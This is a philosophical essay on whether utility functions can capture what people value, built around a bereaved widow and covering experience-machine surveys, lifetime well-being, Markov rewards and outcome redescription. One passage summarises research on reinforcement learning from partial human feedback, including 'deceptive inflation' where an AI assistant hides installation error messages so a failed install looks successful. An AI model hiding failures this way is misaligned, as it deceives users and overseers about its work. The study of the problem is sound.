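Part of what people value about reality is other people. In a later survey by Weijers, 42% of 140 people said they would enter a machine that simulated improved versions of their friends and family. In a second group of 101, who read that all their friends and family had already entered machines, 68% said they would enter, while 32% would stay in reality without their friends and family. The second scenario made real company unavailable, but it also made life outside lonelier, so some of the 68% may have been avoiding loneliness.

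Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill, and acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. Their pill makes a person feel better without changing what she perceives, so it resembles the pill that would end the widow's grief. Refusing either pill is compatible with a utility function over one's own experience, because grief and relief feel different. The widow's refusal fails the test only if she also distinguishes between two griefs that feel the same, such as grief for a husband who loved her and grief for one who convincingly pretended to.

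De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still attributes refusals of the experience machine to status quo bias and risk aversion, and points to users of the virtual world Second Life who find meaning there. He may be right about many people, but the test applies to one person at a time, so a survey cannot settle it for everyone. For anyone who is indifferent between real and simulated lives that feel the same, a utility function over experiences is enough, at least for choices among such lives.

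For others, the observed state may be nearly enough. *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, by Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, describes experiments by Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron about a cheerful man who does not know that his family and friends despise him. People's ratings of how good his life was depended mostly on how he felt, although the deception lowered some of them. A function of experience would often agree with judgements like these, and fail only when facts outside experience are decisive.

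### Scoring an observed state by its average

When no exact function of the observed state exists, one can settle for the average utility of the outcomes behind it:

v(o) = the sum, over all outcomes *x*, of u(x) × P(x | o).

This is Jeffrey's formula for desirability, applied to the proposition that the observer records *o*. Suppose that sincere sympathy is worth 10 to the widow and performed sympathy −2, and that 90% of the sympathetic faces she sees are sincere. A sympathetic face then scores

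0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−2) = 8.8.

This value is 1.2 too low for a sincere face and 10.8 too high for a performed one, but the errors cancel on average because 0.9 × 1.2 and 0.1 × 10.8 are both 1.08.

The score can therefore guide some choices correctly. Suppose a visit to her sister has an 80% chance of a sympathetic face and otherwise a blank one, which scores 0. The visit's average score is 0.8 × 8.8 = 7.04. A visit to a neighbour with a 50% chance of a sympathetic face averages 4.4. These averages equal the true expected utilities if 90% of the sympathetic faces are sincere in both houses. In general, the score is reliable when a choice changes how often each observed state occurs but not the mix of outcomes behind it.

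That condition fails once people can look sympathetic without feeling it. Suppose a firm sends actors to sit with the bereaved. An actor looks sympathetic every time, so his visit scores 8.8, more than the sister's 7.04, although it is really worth −2. Updating the average does not correct the ranking. If actors come to supply half of the sympathetic faces the widow sees, the sincere share falls to 45%, and a sympathetic face scores 0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × (−2) = 3.4. The sister's visit then scores 2.72, still below the actor's 3.4. To rank the visits correctly, the widow needs to know something other than the face, such as who sent the visitor.

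The same problem arises when people train AI systems by judging their work. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of histories, an algorithm estimates how much they value each history, and the system learns to produce histories with high estimates. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when the judges see only part of each history. They assume that a judge compares the average values of the histories she thinks could lie behind what she saw. If the algorithm ignores this and each state always produces the same observation, it learns

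G_obs(s) = the average, over histories *s′* that the judge considers possible after seeing O(s), of G(s′),

where G is the true value of a history. This is the widow's 8.8 again, with the judge's beliefs supplying the 90%. The system then learns to do what looks good. In their example, an AI assistant that is installing software hides the error messages when an installation fails. A user who assumes that no message means no error prefers the hidden failure to the visible one.

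Lang and colleagues prove that a system trained in this way either achieves the best true value on average or goes wrong in at least one of two ways. In *deceptive inflation*, it makes people overestimate its work more than they would overestimate the best system's, as the firm's actors do to the widow. In *overjustification*, it gives up some true value to make good work more visible, like a friend who cares but spends the visit saying so instead of cooking supper. Both problems would disappear if the judge knew exactly how the system behaved and reasoned perfectly about the consequences, which Lang and colleagues call unrealistic. For example, if the widow knew that the firm sends only actors, she would score their visits at −2.

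### Variables in a person's own model

The widow wants sympathy rather than sympathetic faces, so her utility function should take sympathy as an input, but it is less clear what that input is. Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that it cannot be a complete physical description of the world, since people valued things long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. It also cannot be the widow's own estimate of the sympathy she is getting, because she wants people to actually feel it. He concludes that people's values are a function of latent variables in their own models of the world, such as the sympathy felt by the people in the widow's model.

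Wentworth represents a person as an ideal maximiser of expected utility, whose model is a network of causes and effects. She never has to calculate her total utility, only how it differs between her options. If her utility is a sum,

u = f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + f₃(X₃) + …,

and a choice affects only X₃, she can compare the values of f₃ and ignore everything else. She can therefore value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about him.

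Applying such a function to the actual world requires working out what its variables refer to, which Wentworth calls the pointers problem. It sometimes looks solvable, as with "tree", which refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice that examining one tree helps to predict others. But other variables, such as "ghost", probably refer to nothing.

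Suppose there are no spirits, and the widow lights a candle every night so that her husband's spirit will be at peace. A utility function over the outcomes she believes in can still represent her preferences by giving a peaceful spirit a higher number than a restless one. But no actual world state contains either, so a function over actual world states has nothing to assign those numbers to. If she already knows what she would want in a world without spirits, we can add that world to her outcomes and give it a number. She might decide that the candle was for her own comfort, or for her children's. But if all her reasons for mourning depend on the spirit, she may have no idea what she would want without it, so there is no preference yet for a number to represent.

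This is a problem for anyone who wants to help her, including the AI systems that Wentworth is mainly concerned with. A helper who adopts her model will make bad predictions wherever it is wrong, but a better model may have no variable that corresponds to what she values.

One reviewer of the essay thought the problem was important but not very new. Peter de Blanc had already described "ontological crises", in which an agent replaces its model of the world and must carry its goals over to the new one. The reviewer mainly objected that Wentworth treats a person's model as fixed. People learn, so a person is better described as having many hypotheses about the world, and her utility function has to make sense under all of them.

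The reviewer also proposed a way to arrange this. A person has a core model, containing just the distinctions her values depend on, and a function *r* that assigns numbers to its states. Each detailed hypothesis about the world comes with an interpretation, ι, which assigns each of its states to a state of the core model. The utility of a detailed state *x* is then

u(x) = r(ι(x)).

The widow's core model might distinguish only between cousins who feel sympathy and cousins who don't. One hypothesis could place sympathy in the soul and another in the brain, each with its own interpretation. She can switch from the first hypothesis to the second without changing *r*.

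This formula has the same structure as v(O(x)), with her concepts in place of the camera. By the proof at the start of this section, it can represent her preferences only if she is indifferent between any two states that her core model does not distinguish. This condition is much easier to satisfy than the corresponding one for the camera, because the core model can include everything she cares about. But the core model can never change. If it can represent her husband's spirit as at peace or restless, but not his having no spirit, then no interpretation can represent a world without spirits.

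### Recovering values from a partial observer

Even when a latent variable does correspond to something real, judgements about what a person can see may not reveal how much she values it. Suppose an analyst knows that the widow believes 90% of sympathetic faces to be sincere, and learns from her comparisons that such a face is worth 8.8 more to her than a blank one. If sincere sympathy is worth *a* and performed sympathy *b*, then

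0.9a + 0.1b = 8.8.

The true values, 10 and −2, satisfy this equation. So do 8.8 and 8.8, which would describe someone who does not care about sincerity, and 8 and 16, which would describe someone who prefers a good performance to sincerity.

A second kind of evidence can determine both a and b. Suppose she believes that only half of her condolence letters are sincere, and a letter is worth 4 to her. Then 0.5a + 0.5b = 4, and the two equations together have only one solution, a = 10 and b = −2. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that when the algorithm takes the judge's beliefs into account, her feedback determines the value of every history up to a constant and a remaining *ambiguity*, the differences in value that cancel out when she averages over what she cannot see. In some cases the ambiguity is zero. In others it is large enough that a system acting on the wrong solution could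 do arbitrarily badly.

The calculation with the letters assumes that sincerity is worth the same on paper as in person. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) makes a similar assumption by treating the value of a history as a weighted sum of its features, and works out when a judge's feedback is enough to determine the weights. It also assumes that the analyst fully knows how the judge forms her beliefs. A mistake about her beliefs can badly distort the answer. If the analyst wrongly thinks that the widow believes only 70% of sympathetic faces to be sincere, the first equation becomes 0.7a + 0.3b = 8.8. The solution is then a = 16 and b = −8, which makes sincerity appear to matter twice as much to her as it does.

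## Adding the past to the description

A complete description of the present can still leave out something a person cares about, because how much she values a moment can depend on what led to it. An election victory may mean more to a politician who has lost for thirty years than to one who wins on the first attempt. The simplest way to value a whole history is to give each moment a number and add them up. For many preferences, this works only if the description of each moment includes something about the past.

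### Whether a good life is the sum of its moments

David Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, argues that how well a life goes is not the sum of how well off the person is at each moment. He compares a life that rises from a deprived childhood to a happy old age with one that falls from a blissful childhood to a miserable old age. Each moment in one life is matched by an equally good moment in the other, so the sums are equal. Velleman expects most people to think the rising life is better. He thinks they would probably explain that a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse, and he doubts they are assuming that the joys of old age are greater than those of childhood.

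*The Significance of a Life's Shape* (Dale Dorsey, 2015) quotes Larry Temkin's figures for two lives, each divided into five twenty-year periods. In one life, well-being rises from 10 to 30, 50, 70 and 90. In the other, it falls through the same numbers in reverse. Both lives add up to 250, so a simple sum ranks them equally. If the falling life ended at 12 instead of 10, the sum would rank it above the rising one.

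Velleman rejects repairing the sum by giving later years more weight, because he denies that timing is what matters. He suspects that a politician choosing between ten successful years in his thirties and ten in his fifties would be indifferent if he knew nothing else about the two careers. Dorsey agrees about timing. To him, a weekend that begins with a hangover and ends with a good party seems no better than one with the same events in reverse order.

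Velleman compares two possible lives that match in well-being at every moment. In one, ten unhappy years of marriage end in divorce, followed at once by a happy second marriage. In the other, the same ten years lead to happiness in the first marriage. Velleman thinks the life with one marriage may be better because its bad years were not wasted. Similarly, people want to learn from their misfortunes, and would not be satisfied with learning just as much from an encyclopedia.

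The two lives contain the same amounts of well-being in the same order, so by the test in the previous section, no function of those amounts, weighted sum or otherwise, can rank one life above the other. Velleman is writing about what makes a life go well, and someone could disagree with him. But if a person prefers the life with one marriage, no function of her well-being from moment to moment can represent that preference.

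Dorsey accepts that such connections between events matter, but thinks that lifetime well-being can still be the sum of well-being at each moment. Dorsey sees no reason to accept Velleman's assumption that how well off someone is at a moment depends only on what is going on at that moment. Winning the Heisman Trophy, an award for college football players, is surely better for someone who worked towards it for years than for someone who wandered into the ceremony and happened to win. If the work makes the moment of winning itself better, the sum already includes the difference.

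Some invented numbers show how little separates the two views. Let the unhappy decade be worth −10 and the happy one 20, so that each life comes to 10, and suppose that the life with one marriage is better by 5. Velleman would credit the 5 to the life as a whole. Dorsey could credit it to the happy decade, which would then be worth 25, or to the unhappy one, which would be worth −5. The total is 15 in each case. Dorsey himself says that the two views rank lives in the same way, so a person's preferences cannot show which is right. (Velleman also suspects that some turns of plot are so bad that no amount of momentary well-being could make up for them. A fixed bonus or penalty would not capture that.)

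Other philosophers also defend sums. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Weighing Lives*, Broome treats a person's lifetime well-being as the sum of the values of her states at different times. He sets zero at the level where living on would be neither better nor worse for her.

A practical drawback of Dorsey's method is that the value of a moment may depend on events that have not happened yet. Hersch and Weltman (2022), in *A new well-being atomism*, use only facts about the present, but these include the fact that the person has a certain past and could expect a certain future. On their view, an athlete's victory is better because of the painful training that led to it, but the victory does not make the training better in retrospect.

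Hersch and Weltman admit that their account leaves something out. Dorsey imagines a physicist, Albert, who dies a year before he would have completed his life's research, which a former student then finishes for his sake. If an unforeseeable accident had stopped her, Hersch and Weltman could not count it against Albert's life, because he had every reason to expect her to succeed. A utility function for Albert's preferences can still count the accident in the year it happens, as long as the history it evaluates continues past his death.

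### When a sum is possible

A utility function is *additive* if it is a sum of separate numbers for separate parts of an outcome. Suppose that a history has two parts, *a* and *b*, and that

u(a, b) = f(a) + g(b).

If a person prefers (a, b) to (a′, b), then f(a) + g(b) > f(a′) + g(b), so f(a) > f(a′). She must therefore also prefer (a, b′) to (a′, b′) for any other second part b′. Her ranking of one part must be the same whatever the other part is, a condition called *separability*.

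With more than two parts, the condition must hold for every group of parts. *Separability*, a chapter of a textbook on decision theory, gives the example of someone looking for a flat. At £500 a month she prefers 50 square metres in the centre to 40 at the beach, but at £400 she prefers the one at the beach. Even if she always prefers a lower rent for the same size and location, no sum of numbers for size, location and rent can represent her preferences, because her ranking of size and location together depends on the rent.

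Debreu proved in 1960 that separability is also sufficient for an additive function when at least three parts matter to the person and her preferences meet some further technical conditions, completeness and transitivity among them. With only two parts, she must also satisfy *double cancellation*: if (a₁, b₁) is at least as good as (a₂, b₂), and (a₂, b₃) is at least as good as (a₃, b₁), then (a₁, b₃) must be at least as good as (a₃, b₂). To see why a sum requires this, write the two assumptions as inequalities between sums and add them together. The terms f(a₂) and g(b₁) appear on both sides and cancel, leaving

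f(a₁) + g(b₃) ≥ f(a₃) + g(b₂).

Additive utility functions are much simpler than others. If someone cares about ten independent yes-or-no matters, an additive function needs only ten numbers, one for each matter, while a non-additive function may need one for each of the 1,024 possible combinations.

But preferences over time often fail the condition. Sums of pain over time rely on it too. The textbook chapter describes someone who likes a glass of wine, but not every day. Whether she wants wine tonight depends on whether she had some yesterday, so adding up a number for each day can't represent her preferences. The chapter suggests that in such cases the list leaves out something the person wants. The wine drinker wants variety, which is not a property of any single day.

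### A promise

Promises also connect one time to another. Suppose that a dying man may or may not have asked his wife to promise him a brass band at his funeral. When the day comes, she can pay for a band or not. The four possible histories have these values for her:

| | She pays | She does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| She promised | 2 | −3 |
| She promised nothing | −1 | 0 |

If a sum fits, there are numbers *f* for what happened at the deathbed and *g* for what happens at the funeral, such that

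f(promise) + g(pay) = 2
f(promise) + g(not pay) = −3
f(no promise) + g(pay) = −1
f(no promise) + g(not pay) = 0.

Subtracting the "not pay" equation from the "pay" equation gives g(pay) − g(not pay) = 5 for the pair with a promise and −1 for the pair without one. These can't both be true. Changing the values in the table doesn't help as long as she would rather pay when she has promised and would rather not pay when she hasn't, because the first preference requires g(pay) to be greater than g(not pay) and the second requires it to be smaller.

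The solution is to let the state at the funeral record whether a promise is outstanding. Paying with a promise outstanding and paying without one are then different steps, and a reward function *r* can give them different numbers:

r(outstanding, pay) = 2
r(outstanding, not pay) = −3
r(none, pay) = −1
r(none, not pay) = 0.

If we assign 0 to whatever happened at the deathbed, each history's numbers add up to its value in the table. Making a promise turns the record on, and keeping the promise turns it off. The same four numbers work for a longer history in which she makes one promise after another, if nothing else in the past matters to her. If breaking a promise is worse after she has already broken three, the state must also record how many she has broken.

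### The reward hypothesis

Computer scientists face the same problem in *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which states that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward. In practice, most reward functions are *Markov*, meaning that the reward for a step depends only on the current state and action.

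*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines which tasks Markov reward functions can express. In its setup, Alice wants to convey a task to a learner, Bob, through rewards alone. Her task may be a set of acceptable policies (rules that pick an action for every state), a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories. The paper proves that each of these kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

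One of their examples has two states and two actions. Bob must choose a different action in each state, but Alice does not mind which action goes with which state. Take the simplest version, in which either action moves him to the other state. Let x₁ and x₂ be what the two actions contribute to his total reward in one state, and y₁ and y₂ what they contribute in the other. The acceptable policies have the totals

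x₁ + y₂ and x₂ + y₁,

and the unacceptable ones have

x₁ + y₁ and x₂ + y₂.

Each pair adds up to x₁ + x₂ + y₁ + y₂, so the acceptable policies cannot both score higher than the unacceptable ones. The promise has the same structure, since the widow wants her action at the funeral to match what she said at the deathbed.

Abel and colleagues also mention the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, where any direction will do. If the state is just Bob's position, no reward function can express this task. If the state also recorded his last move, Alice could reward him for repeating it.

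Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, they found some sets that no reward function could express. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another, though these trends may not hold in other environments. They give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or determines that none exists. A function it finds may not work in other environments, because some tasks have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single function that works in all of them.

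### The condition for step-by-step rewards

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which preferences fit the hypothesis. They begin with preferences over gambles whose prizes are whole histories. If these preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, there is a utility function *u* over histories. One can then define the reward for a step *t* after a history *h* as the utility that the step adds:

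r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

When these rewards are added up, every intermediate term cancels, and the total is the utility of the whole history (taking the utility of the empty history as 0). Such a sum therefore always exists for someone who can remember everything. Abel and colleagues' impossibility results, about acceptable actions and repeated moves, apply to sums of rewards over a fixed set of states. They do not limit utility functions over whole histories, which need not be sums and can directly give the widow's four histories the values in the table.

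A Markov reward function has to manage without the history. For this, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*. Take any two histories A and B, and put the same step *t* in front of both. The difference in utility between them may shrink, but only by a factor γ(t) that depends on the step alone:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)),

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. The condition can also be stated without utilities. If γ(t) is 1, the person must be indifferent between two coin tosses, one giving her "t, then A" or B, and the other giving her "t, then B" or A. Either way she has an even chance of A and an even chance of B, and *t* happens half the time. She must not mind which history it is attached to.

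Bowling and colleagues prove that a person's preferences meet all five conditions exactly when there is a utility function of the form

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h).

If B is the empty history, the fifth condition gives the formula, where r(t) is the utility of the single step *t*. The formula generalises a more familiar one in which each day's weight is a fixed fraction of the previous day's.

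The widow's preferences fail the fifth condition. Let A be paying for the band and B not paying, and treat a history with no earlier step as one without a promise. Then u(A) − u(B) is −1. Adding a promise before both changes the difference to 5, so γ(promise) would have to be −5, which is outside the permitted range. If γ could be any number from zero upwards, the fifth condition would be equivalent to Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's earlier condition that adding the same first step to two histories never changes their order. Their condition is separability again, with the first step as one part and the rest of the history as the other.

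The theorem depends on how one interprets the hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some point on, the histories it produces are at least as good. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this a natural choice but only one of several. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the completeness condition excludes anyone whose goals include values that cannot be compared.

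Adding the past to the state description does not make every preference representable by a utility function. Suppose someone wants to be as comfortable as possible while keeping her average number of broken promises below a limit. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a limit on an average can violate independence. A gamble that breaks the limit may become acceptable, and even preferable, when mixed with a safer one. In that case, her choices do not maximize the expected value of any utility function over histories, however much each history records. But recording the past does help represent the preferences of someone who wants her total reward to be predictable. If her first reward was high by chance, she may want a low one next, and a utility function can reflect this if the state records the first reward.

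### Goals about what could have happened

In another example from Abel and colleagues, Alice wants Bob to take action 2 in the starting state and action 1 in the other state. But action 2 keeps him in the starting state, so he never reaches the other one and collects the same rewards whatever he would have done there. Bowling and colleagues exclude such tasks by assuming that policies that produce the same histories are equally good.

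People have preferences about what they would have done in situations that never arose. A widow whose husband died suddenly may want it to be true that she would have nursed him through a long illness. A utility function over events cannot represent this preference, even if it covers her whole life, because the events are the same whether she would have nursed him or left him. The full world state might still distinguish the two cases, if what she would have done depended on facts about her character at the time. But then the function needs an input that her actual behaviour may never reveal.

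### What a larger state costs

Recording one more yes-or-no fact can double the number of states. If the widow has made promises to ten people, and each promise may or may not be outstanding, there are 1,024 versions of every situation she might be in. Recording the whole history adds far more states. If one of ten things happens each day, a 30-day month has 10³⁰ possible histories. Abel and colleagues doubt that a program could reasonably learn rewards that depend on whole histories, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited memory may be unable even to compute them.

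Most of the past can usually be left out. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives the smallest memory that a person's preferences require, for decisions over a fixed number of periods. Two histories can share a state if they meet three conditions:

- They end in the same physical circumstances.
- She is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, as long as it is the same plan for both.
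- They remain equivalent after any further step that is the same for both.

Under Haskell's assumptions, no smaller memory is enough to evaluate the widow's options step by step, though the evaluation need not be a sum. The state can omit the day of the week on which she made her promise if she does not care about it, but it must include the date if she would feel worse about breaking an older promise. One assumption is that she never disagrees with her future self about which plan is better, although people often do.

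A larger state is also harder to observe. A camera at the funeral can record whether there is a band, but an outsider can learn about the deathbed promise only from the widow, who may misremember it. Estimating the numbers also takes more evidence. If the state contains her whole history, it never occurs twice, so an observer has to guess the value of her next choice from earlier choices that seem similar. Deciding which choices are similar requires some idea of what she cares about.

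## Writing meaning into the outcome

If one woman feels a birth as an achievement and another merely endures hers, a modeller can describe the two births as different outcomes. The first becomes "a birth without an epidural, felt as an achievement". This is the standard defence of utility functions against examples in which meaning matters, and it fits Savage's requirement that consequences specify everything a person cares about. But a modeller who may add anything to an outcome can reconcile any behaviour with a utility function.

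### When the other options matter

The economist Amartya Sen published a well-known example in 1993. Someone who chooses first takes the medium piece of cake from a plate with a small, a medium and a large piece, but takes the small piece if the plate has only the small and medium ones. She never takes the largest piece, out of politeness. Her choices violate the *contraction* condition, which requires that an option chosen from a menu is still chosen when other options are removed. No ranking of the three pieces fits both choices, because medium would have to rank above small for the first and below it for the second.

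In Sen's other example, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea. When the acquaintance offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, she decides not to go. Baccelli and Mongin note in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (2021) that the menu matters for different reasons in the two examples. The diner is following a rule, and the menu determines what the rule requires, whereas the guest has learned something about her acquaintance from the menu.

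The economist Walter Bossert deals with the guest by treating the visit as uncertain. She has always preferred tea in a house without drugs to staying away, and staying away to tea in a house with cocaine. Give these outcomes the invented utilities 10, 0 and −20, and suppose she starts out 95% sure that the house has no drugs. The visit then has an expected utility of

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5,

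so she accepts. The offer of cocaine lowers the value of tea at the house to −20, so she stays away. Her beliefs have changed and her utilities have not. An epidural can work in the same way, if a woman takes the midwife's offer of one as a sign that the labour will be long.

The diner learns nothing from the plate, so in her case the pieces of cake have to be described differently. If the options are described as "the largest piece", "the second-largest piece" and so on, she takes the second-largest piece both times. A birth without pain relief may also need to be redescribed. A woman who turned down an epidural may feel that she chose the birth she had, but if no anaesthetist was free, she may see the same pain as mere bad luck.

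### How relabelling makes any choices consistent

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome imagines a man called Maurice who makes three choices:

| On offer | Maurice chooses |
|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome |
| Mountaineering or home | Mountaineering |

These choices form a cycle, so no utility function over the three options fits them. Maurice explains that staying at home looks cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. Staying at home therefore counts as two different outcomes. He ranks home (instead of Rome) first, Rome second, mountaineering third and home (instead of mountaineering) last, and utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking.

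Maurice's explanation is plausible, but the relabelling would have worked without it. Label every option with the menu it came from. Each labelled option now occurs in only one choice, so its number never has to agree with any other choice. Let

u(option, menu) = 1 if he chose the option from that menu, and 0 if he did not.

Maurice maximised this function in all three choices. If he had chosen differently, another function of the same form would have fitted just as well. The same method works for any person and any number of options. If someone chooses differently from the same menu on Monday and on Tuesday, we can include the day in the label too. Every possible pattern of behaviour therefore maximises some utility function, so we learn nothing about Maurice from the fact that his does. Broome calls this the emptiness problem.

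Relabelling also hides real mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone choosing between boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. In each comparison, the balls of the other two colours seem equally attractive to her, presumably because she misses some small differences. Nothing suggests that what a box means to her depends on which other box is on offer, yet labelling each box with its menu removes her preference cycle as easily as it removes Maurice's.

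Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's experiment about a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. But most also prefer a one-in-three chance that nobody dies to the certain death of 400, although these are the same two policies. These preferences are consistent if "saved" and "not dead" may count as different outcomes.

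The decision theorist Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that when outcomes are redescribed to include their meaning, "no longer is zero the same as zero". Tversky warned that without constraints on the outcomes, utility theory is empty both as a description of behaviour and as advice. For example, someone who tells a widow that her choices about mourning are inconsistent has to rule out descriptions that would make those choices consistent.

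The philosopher Donald Davidson still had a reason to look for consistent descriptions. If "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what it meant to measure length with numbers, and he thought the same of "preferred to". When a person's choices seem to go in a circle, we should therefore first ask what she took herself to be choosing. This is a reason to listen to Maurice's explanation, but not to accept every label that would make his choices consistent.

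### Which differences may count

Broome answers the emptiness problem by distinguishing two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. If it is rational for Maurice to mind looking like a coward, staying at home counts as two outcomes and his choices are consistent. Otherwise it counts as one, and his choices are circular. Broome also considers treating the outcomes as distinct in either case, but requiring Maurice to be indifferent between them unless the difference justifies a preference.

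Both rules sometimes forbid a single preference, whatever else the person prefers. *Humeans*, named after the philosopher David Hume, cannot accept this. Hume wrote that it need not be unreasonable to prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger. Moderate Humeans require only that a person's preferences be consistent with one another. Broome argues that they have no grounds for rejecting any of Maurice's labels, so this requirement excludes nothing Maurice might do. Broome concludes that a moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

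One objection to Broome's rule is that it brings in a standard from outside the person's preferences. Suppose a widow likes to wear her husband's watch, but never on a Friday, and can't say why. If the day of the week cannot justify a preference, wearing the watch is the same outcome every day. On Thursday she ranks it above leaving the watch at home, and on Friday she ranks it below, so she counts as inconsistent under the rule. Yet she knows what she wants, and a utility function that includes the day can easily represent it. The rule may be right for judging whether she is rational, but it is too strict for testing whether a utility function can represent her preferences.

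Baccelli and Mongin point out that "rational" is ambiguous here. It could mean that the choice makes sense given the person's aims, in which case the diner's politeness is enough. It could also mean that the aims themselves are justified, in which case someone has to decide whether being polite about cake is a good aim. They prefer the first, weaker sense, which decision theorists mostly use. But an objection from the philosopher James Dreier applies even to this sense. A reason that would make someone's choices consistent need not be her actual reason. The diner may have taken the small piece because she misjudged its size.

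Dreier suggests asking Maurice whether he would prefer home (instead of Rome) to mountaineering. Maurice can never face this choice, because if he chooses between home and mountaineering, the alternative to home is mountaineering, not Rome. But if he can imagine the choice and would choose home, then he does care which alternative he turns down by staying home.

Mamou replies with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for a different reason. She likes skiing more than staying at home, and Rome more than skiing, but she would be homesick in Rome if she knew she could have stayed at home. Her choices also make sense, but she fails Dreier's test because the test question is about home, while the outcome that changes with the menu for her is Rome. To avoid missing such cases, one would have to ask about every pair of options. Labelling each option with its menu gives six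 options and 15 pairs, only three of which could ever be real choices.

Mamou proposes dividing the work between two theories. Decision theory starts from a description of the options and assumes that it includes everything the person cares about. Maurice is inconsistent on the description with three outcomes and consistent on the one with four, but he cannot claim that both are complete. A separate theory of how to represent decisions, which Mamou thinks philosophers should develop, would determine which description is right. This answers Broome only if the new theory can sometimes show that Maurice's description is wrong. Otherwise any behaviour can still count as consistent.

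A simpler rule is to distinguish two outcomes exactly when the person actually prefers one of them. Baccelli and Mongin consider this the best of the proposed rules, though they doubt that asking people will always show which outcomes they distinguish. The diner can say whether she was being polite, but few people could say whether winning nothing in one lottery is, for them, a different outcome from winning nothing in another.

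### Labels that could turn out wrong

A label is more informative if it names something that can recur in other choices. Suppose Maurice assigns 4 to home, 3 to Rome and 2 to mountaineering, and looking cowardly subtracts 3. These numbers fit his three choices. They also imply that he will go to Rome if he can choose among all three, since staying at home would score only 4 − 3 = 1, and that he will stay at home if nobody would ever hear that he could have gone mountaineering. Either prediction could turn out to be wrong. The function that gave 1 to whatever he chose makes no prediction about a set of options he has not yet faced.

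Regret is a label of this kind. Defenders of expected utility use it to explain why many people in Allais's example choose L2, the certain $2,400, over L1, but L3 over L4. They say that winning nothing in L1 comes with regret. Baccelli and Mongin object that this defence counts only some of the regrets. Someone prone to regret would also regret taking the certain $2,400 if one of tickets 2 to 34 came up, since L1 would have paid $2,500.

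Suppose that a person's regret is the difference between the utility of what she won and of what the other lottery would have paid on the same ticket. When she chooses between L1 and L2, ticket 1 would make her regret L1 by

u($2,400) − u($0),

and tickets 2 to 34 would make her regret L2 by

u($2,500) − u($2,400).

The remaining tickets pay the same either way. When she chooses between L3 and L4, she faces exactly the same possible regrets on the same tickets. If regret leads her to choose L2 over L1, it should therefore also lead her to choose L4 over L3, and many people do the opposite. (Regret can produce their choices if the two lotteries are drawn separately, as in one well-known theory.)

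Disappointment works better. It compares a prize with what the person could expect from her own lottery. Baccelli and Mongin use a rule of this kind by the decision theorist David Bell. In a simple version with an invented cost, each dollar by which a prize falls short of the lottery's average costs her 50 cents:

| Lottery | Average prize | Average shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $2,409 | $30 | 2,394 |
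| L2 | $2,400 | $0 | 2,400 |
| L3 | $825 | $553 | 549 |
| L4 | $816 | $539 | 547 |

She now prefers L2 to L1 and L3 to L4, as many people do. With a cost of 20 cents, she would prefer L1 to L2, and with 70 cents, she would prefer L4 to L3. The same cost also has to fit her choices among other gambles, so the description could turn out to be wrong.

Baccelli and Mongin do not count this as a success for expected utility. Including regret in the outcome respects the sure-thing principle but does not fit the choices. Including disappointment fits them, but only by comparing prizes across tickets, which the principle forbids. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would rather keep the expected-utility rule and put the constraints on the utility function. The prize is then "nothing, $2,409 short of the average", and its utility takes the disappointment into account. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected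 Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, had called this approach "utterly unpractical" for regret, and Schwarz concedes that they may be right. He thinks it unfortunate that people use the name "expected utility theory" for two different projects. One makes utility depend only on material goods such as money, and allows the rule for combining utilities to change. The other makes utility depend on everything the person cares about, which is necessary for someone who wants a painful experience because of its meaning.

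### Outcomes that cannot occur

"Nothing, $2,409 short of the average" can't be a prize in L3, because the average there is only $825. Detailed descriptions like this tie an outcome to its circumstances, which makes more acts impossible, and Savage's theorem requires preferences over those acts too.

Suppose that a monitor suggests a baby may be in danger during labour. There are two states, danger and no danger, and three outcomes that matter to the mother:

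- relief at a narrow escape, which requires that there was danger
- losing the baby to the danger, which also requires it
- an uneventful birth, which requires that there was none

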